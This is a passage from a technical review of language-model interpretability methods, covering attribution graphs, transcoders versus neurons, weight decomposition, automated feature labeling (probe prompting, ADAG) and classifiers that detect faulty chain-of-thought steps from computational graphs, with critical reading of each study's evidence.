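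Feucht and colleagues also show that the shape of a model's representations can suggest a method the model doesn't use, so the method still has to be tested. Llama finds "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting the result to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, which suggests that it would find the answer by moving around that circle. When the researchers copied the internal result from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.

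### Using the model's own neurons

Replacing transcoder features with the original neurons avoids the risk that a separately trained network has learned its own mechanism. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because they considered them too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons also looked worse than they are because earlier comparisons of circuit size used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which mixes the neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller.

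They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to agree with "managers". They ran the original model with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation, and found that a circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. This comes close to the direct test that transcoder-based graphs still lack, although it uses simple sentences from templates.

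Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas example in neurons. Small groups of them represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those groups changed the answer. Finding the same chain without a transcoder is encouraging, but the two methods aren't fully independent. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns and normalization when they trace a circuit, so both methods would miss the same effects on attention.

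*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests that the agreement also arises because many transcoder features are copies of neurons. The paper examines 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It counts a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. Such features are a small part of most dictionaries but account for around half of all feature activity in late layers. In attribution graphs, they make up no more than a third of the nodes in early layers, but at least 40% in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders.

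The remaining features look less trustworthy on several tests. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Neuron features alone accounted for all of that similarity, and the other features reached only 0.05. Most of the features that reappeared when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start were neuron features. Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

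Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. In a search for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of 1,500 cases, and the best neuron in almost none. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder combined neurons into clean "red" features. Matching Jacobians is also a narrow test because it measures only small changes, and by Olah's argument, a good transcoder probably shouldn't match perfectly.

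The paper's preliminary evidence on CLTs fits the concern about shortcuts. In two open CLTs, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection, which also applies to its own graphs. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced the next, but not the rule that connects them. Nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone, so the paper argues that explaining the graph is not the same as explaining the computation.

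Someone with an unpruned transcoder graph could recover an output's score by adding up its incoming edges. But this only reproduces numbers already stored for one prompt, and it no longer works once the graph is pruned.

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the model's form unchanged and split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They train the decomposition to find pieces that the model can do without on a given input. The model must keep working when any combination of these unneeded pieces is switched off, even one that an adversary has chosen to cause the most damage. This rules out a decomposition that memorizes inputs by giving each one its own piece, because switching on several of those pieces at once would ruin the output.

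The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. In one example, the graph's size depends heavily on the definition of "unneeded". After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. If everything outside the graph is switched off, 14 nodes are enough to produce the bracket. If an adversary is allowed to switch some of the outside pieces back on, that graph fails and the researchers need 158 nodes.

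The stricter test also shows more accurately which parts the model needs. Removing the layer 1 attention pieces at the last token reduced the original model's probability to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the larger graph with everything else off, the probability stayed near 1, wrongly suggesting that attention in that layer was irrelevant. Under the adversarial test, the probability fell to 0.021. A small graph can therefore reproduce the right answer and still be badly misleading about what the model needs.

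The method has its own weaknesses. The decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but by 40.2 after 320 steps. The model is also tiny, and the researchers say they don't know how robust a faithful explanation must be.

### When no true answer is known

If two tools produce conflicting graphs of the same output, at least one graph is wrong or incomplete. The conflict shows that some of what a reader sees comes from the choice of tool, but not which graph describes the model more accurately, and both may be wrong. Graphs can also differ without conflicting. For example, a table of last digits and a clock with ten positions can describe the same calculation.

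The license graphs do conflict. Removing the general verb features should make "sell" less likely even on the memorized text if the PLT is right, but should make little difference if the CLT is. The steering experiment favors the PLT, but it changed the PLT's own features and pushed them below zero. A fairer test would ablate the original neurons behind those features, or block the connection between the layers involved, and let attention patterns change in response.

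## What people and programs recover from the graphs

An accurate graph of the model's mechanism is of little use if readers misunderstand its features. In most case studies nobody can check for this, because the example texts people use to label a feature are also the main evidence that the label is right.

### Mistakes by expert readers

Addition is an exception, because researchers can check a feature on every two-digit problem. Ameisen and colleagues found "numerous mistakes" in their labels this way, including the label for the "6 plus 9" feature, which they had thought represented sums ending in 5. They also struggled to distinguish features that represent approximate sizes at different scales, and to tell whether some features responded only to a few particular numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the texts.

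More examples of the same kind would not have corrected the first mistake. Every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 ends in 5, so all the feature's examples fit the wrong label. The feature doesn't activate on 32 + 43, which also ends in 5. This is evidence against the label, but a list of the feature's strongest examples can't include it. An intervention on 36 + 59 might not help either, since suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit whichever label is right.

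Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where a reader may face dozens of slightly different features.

Checking labels also adds to the roughly two hours an experienced person needs for one prompt. Automation has only partly replaced such people. In 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

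### User studies

No published study appears to have measured whether people who use an attribution-graph explorer correctly explain the model's computation, how long they take, or whether they are more confident when they are right. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also found no standalone audit of how faithful CLTs or attribution graphs are. It found only a subjective estimate of how often the graphs explain a behavior.

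Usage figures can't show whether people's explanations are correct, because someone with a convincing wrong explanation is probably as likely to share a graph as someone with a correct one.

The closest thing to a user study is a test of ELIA, a website with three pages that each analyze the language model OLMo 2 in a different way. One page shows a simplified attribution graph, with feature labels and an explanation written by a second model. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) had 18 computer science undergraduates use all three pages and answer three multiple-choice questions about each, in a session of about an hour. Novices averaged 95% correct, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The students rated the graph page well above the page that highlights influential words in the prompt.

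The scores are too close to the maximum to show who understood more. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between scores and experience with language models, and suggest that the system lowered the barrier for beginners. But the correlation they measured was 0.30, and a study would need about 85 people to detect one of that size reliably. The averages apparently combine all three pages, and they don't show whether answers came from the written explanation or the graph.

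The explanations were mostly accurate about the graphs. An automatic checker confirmed 45 of the 46 statements in the overviews, but only against the data behind the graph. If the graph left out an important step, a student could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the model.

Paying people to check interpretations need not cost much. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), six people each received $10 to audit interpretations of circuits in an image model, which took about 44 minutes. This kind of audit checks whether an existing interpretation looks right, but to test an explorer, researchers would need a mechanism they already know, such as the hand-built XOR network. They could give readers only the pruned graph and ask them to predict the results of interventions and state how confident they are.

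### Probe prompting

Probe prompting is meant to avoid some of these labeling mistakes by testing each feature on short texts written for the purpose. Birardi introduced the method in 2025. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested a revised version on CLT graphs of Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

1. Rank the features by influence and keep enough of them to cover 95% of the total.
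2. Have a language model pick out the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five short probe prompts about them. One probe for the Dallas prompt is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Run the probes. For each feature, record the token on which it is most active, how consistent that token is across probes, and how widely the activity spreads.
4. Apply fixed rules that give each feature a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" becomes a "Texas" feature. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" becomes a "say" feature, and takes its name from a content word nearby.
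5. Merge features with the same role and name into a supernode, and drop features whose role or name varies too much between probes.

The probes can change a feature's label. One feature in layer 20 fires on "is", "the" and "as" in the probes, most strongly just before "capital", and the method labels it "say capital". From the Dallas prompt alone, where it is active on the final "is", a reader might think it detects that word. The whole analysis takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU.

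For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a graph that a person had annotated. Neither score depends on the groups' names. The higher scores don't show that the automatic groups are better, because the person pinned only 21 features, and a selection more than 20 times as large should account for more of the influence. The hand-made graph also appears to be the one that Hanna and colleagues published, which uses PLTs, and those tend to have lower replacement scores.

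Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the labels with interventions. They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention respond to the change, which makes success less automatic than when attention is fixed. In one comparison, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about each of the other 49 states.

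| Features amplified | Prompts switched to "Austin", out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 |
| Hand-picked features with shuffled labels | 0 |

The hand-made groups did almost as well with an average of 4 amplified features as the automatic groups did with 97. A skilled reader can evidently find a few features that matter. This comparison covers only the Texas features, because no hand-made graphs exist for the other states.

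The labels carry information, since shuffling them removed all the successes. But the gap between 40 and 6 successes exaggerates their value. The researchers tried seven combinations of the labeled groups, such as state and capital without city, and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. They had only one combination to try for the 100 most influential features. If each combination counts separately, the success rate is 30% for the labeled groups and 12% for the most influential features.

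The same caution applies to the main results, which cover four kinds of question. The middle column below shows results using all the labeled groups at a standard strength, while the other two show the best of several attempts.

| Question | Best combination | All groups, standard strength | Random features, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% |
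| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The figures for random features contain at least one error. For state capitals, the paper gives 4.6% for single random sets but 0.7% for the best of three, which is impossible if the same scoring rule applies to both. Either way, the labeled features did much better than random ones, except perhaps on paintings.

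Removing an answer was much easier than replacing it. At the standard strength, intervening on random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than intervening on the labeled features did for three of the four kinds of question. The disappearance of an answer when a reader suppresses a large supernode is therefore weak evidence that the supernode's label is correct. Making the model give a particular new answer is a much better test.

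Birardi and Paulo also report how stable the features are across prompts. For each of 97 entities, such as a city or a painting, they wrote five differently worded questions. The average overlap between feature sets ranged from 0.29 for paintings to 0.47 for state capitals, where 1 means identical sets. Two graphs with 100 features each and an overlap of 0.47 would share about 64 features. Overlap was generally higher in early layers than in late ones.

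They interpret this as stability across wordings, but the 1,225 comparisons for state capitals are exactly the number of pairs among 50 states. The figures may therefore measure the overlap between, say, the Dallas and Oakland graphs, and not between two wordings of the Dallas question. If so, the graphs should overlap less in late layers because the answers differ.

When a feature appeared in the graphs of two different entities, the method usually gave it compatible roles in both. The share of these features that received unrelated labels was 7% for state capitals and 40% for books. The researchers attribute the higher share partly to trouble matching literary names.

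The evidence covers one small model, in English, on questions that need two steps of factual recall. The English version produced incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi added French function words. The exact cutoffs seem to matter little, since moving each of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

A more serious limit is that the names come from concepts a language model generated in advance. If Gemma reached "Austin" partly through a concept that no probe covers, the method would drop that concept's features or name them after something else. The method left more than 60% of the Dallas features out of its eight groups.

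### ADAG

Another automated method groups units by what affects them and what they affect, then names the groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the same team had traced before. The paper doesn't use transcoder features, so the results may not carry over to the graphs on Neuronpedia.

Each neuron receives an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. If $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the embedding of the prompt's token $i$, and $\ell_j$ the logit of candidate output $j$, the entries are

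$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f}$$

The first list shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate. People usually label a unit from the text around the point where it fires and the tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues found that this misses a lot. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

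To decide which neurons belong together, the software compares their profiles on each prompt. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and $b$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the result is 0.72. If the neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, $b$ and the result are both zero, whereas a plain average would still be 0.45. The software averages these similarities over prompts and divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

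On prompts about state capitals, this largely solved the problem described earlier, in which supernode members with opposite effects cancel out. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not sharply separated: on a scale from −1 to 1, their separation was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

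A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. A second model tries to predict the group's profile from each description alone, and the software keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values. Arora and colleagues used the same method to score an expert's descriptions of eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt.

| Average correlation | Expert | Language model |
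|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favors the language model, because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts at each description, chosen by the same score they report. That score measures how useful a description is to another language model, which may differ from how well a person would understand it. Still, the expert's average of 0.648 suggests that even someone with the right groups and the relevant data often describes the groups' effects imprecisely.

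Some steering results on the Dallas prompt matched the labels. Switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. But most of the 64 groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone, so these tests provide little evidence about whether their labels are right.

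A second case shows that a plausible label can suggest the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt about medication that led Llama to give harmful advice in 28% of its responses. Switching off a group whose label mentions redirecting to safety raised this to 88%, as a reader would expect. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it from 28% to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it from 28% to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. The method found groups that strongly affect the model's behavior, but a reader who used the labels to choose which ones to suppress could have made the model less safe.

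### Detecting faulty reasoning steps

A program can also extract information from a graph without labeling anything. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in October 2025, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether graphs of correct reasoning steps differ from graphs of incorrect ones. They trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model work step by step through true-or-false expressions, arithmetic, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection.

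For the first two tasks, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model and reviewed many of its judgments by hand.

They then built a graph for each step, pruned it to about 80% of the influence, and summarized it in three sets of numbers:

- Overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the model's output.
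- The average, maximum and spread of the features' activations and influence, and the number of active features in each layer.
- Measures of how the nodes connect, such as the density of edges and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

A classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. The scores below are the chance, in percent, that it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50.

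| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal states, including simple classifiers trained on the average state during each step. The graph classifier beat all of them on every task. It isn't a practical error detector yet, and Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems.

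A classifier trained on one task was of limited use on another. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8 on true-or-false expressions, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance and gave 70.6 on word problems. The researchers conclude that different kinds of errors leave different patterns in the graphs. However, the classifier may have learned which expressions or kinds of step are difficult in each task, without detecting the error itself.

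Measures of the connections between nodes contributed the least to the classifier's score. On arithmetic, removing them lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the statistics on activation and influence lowered it to 88.3. Much of the classifier's information comes from how many features are active and how strongly, whereas a reader uses a graph mainly to follow its arrows.

Successful prediction shows that some information about errors survives both the transcoders and pruning, but not that anyone can understand the errors from the graph. The classifier never uses the features' meanings, so shuffling the labels within each layer wouldn't change its score, but it would turn a person's explanation into nonsense. The classifier could also work on an unfaithful graph, because the number of active features could differ between correct and incorrect steps even if a transcoder took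 a shortcut that the model doesn't take.

In a few cases, Zhao and colleagues did go from predicting an error to explaining it. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7. The classifier flagged this step, partly because of an unusually strong activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a last-layer feature they associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. A feature that late probably promotes the word "Multiply" directly, so the experiment explains how the wrong operation reached the output, but not why the model selected that operation.
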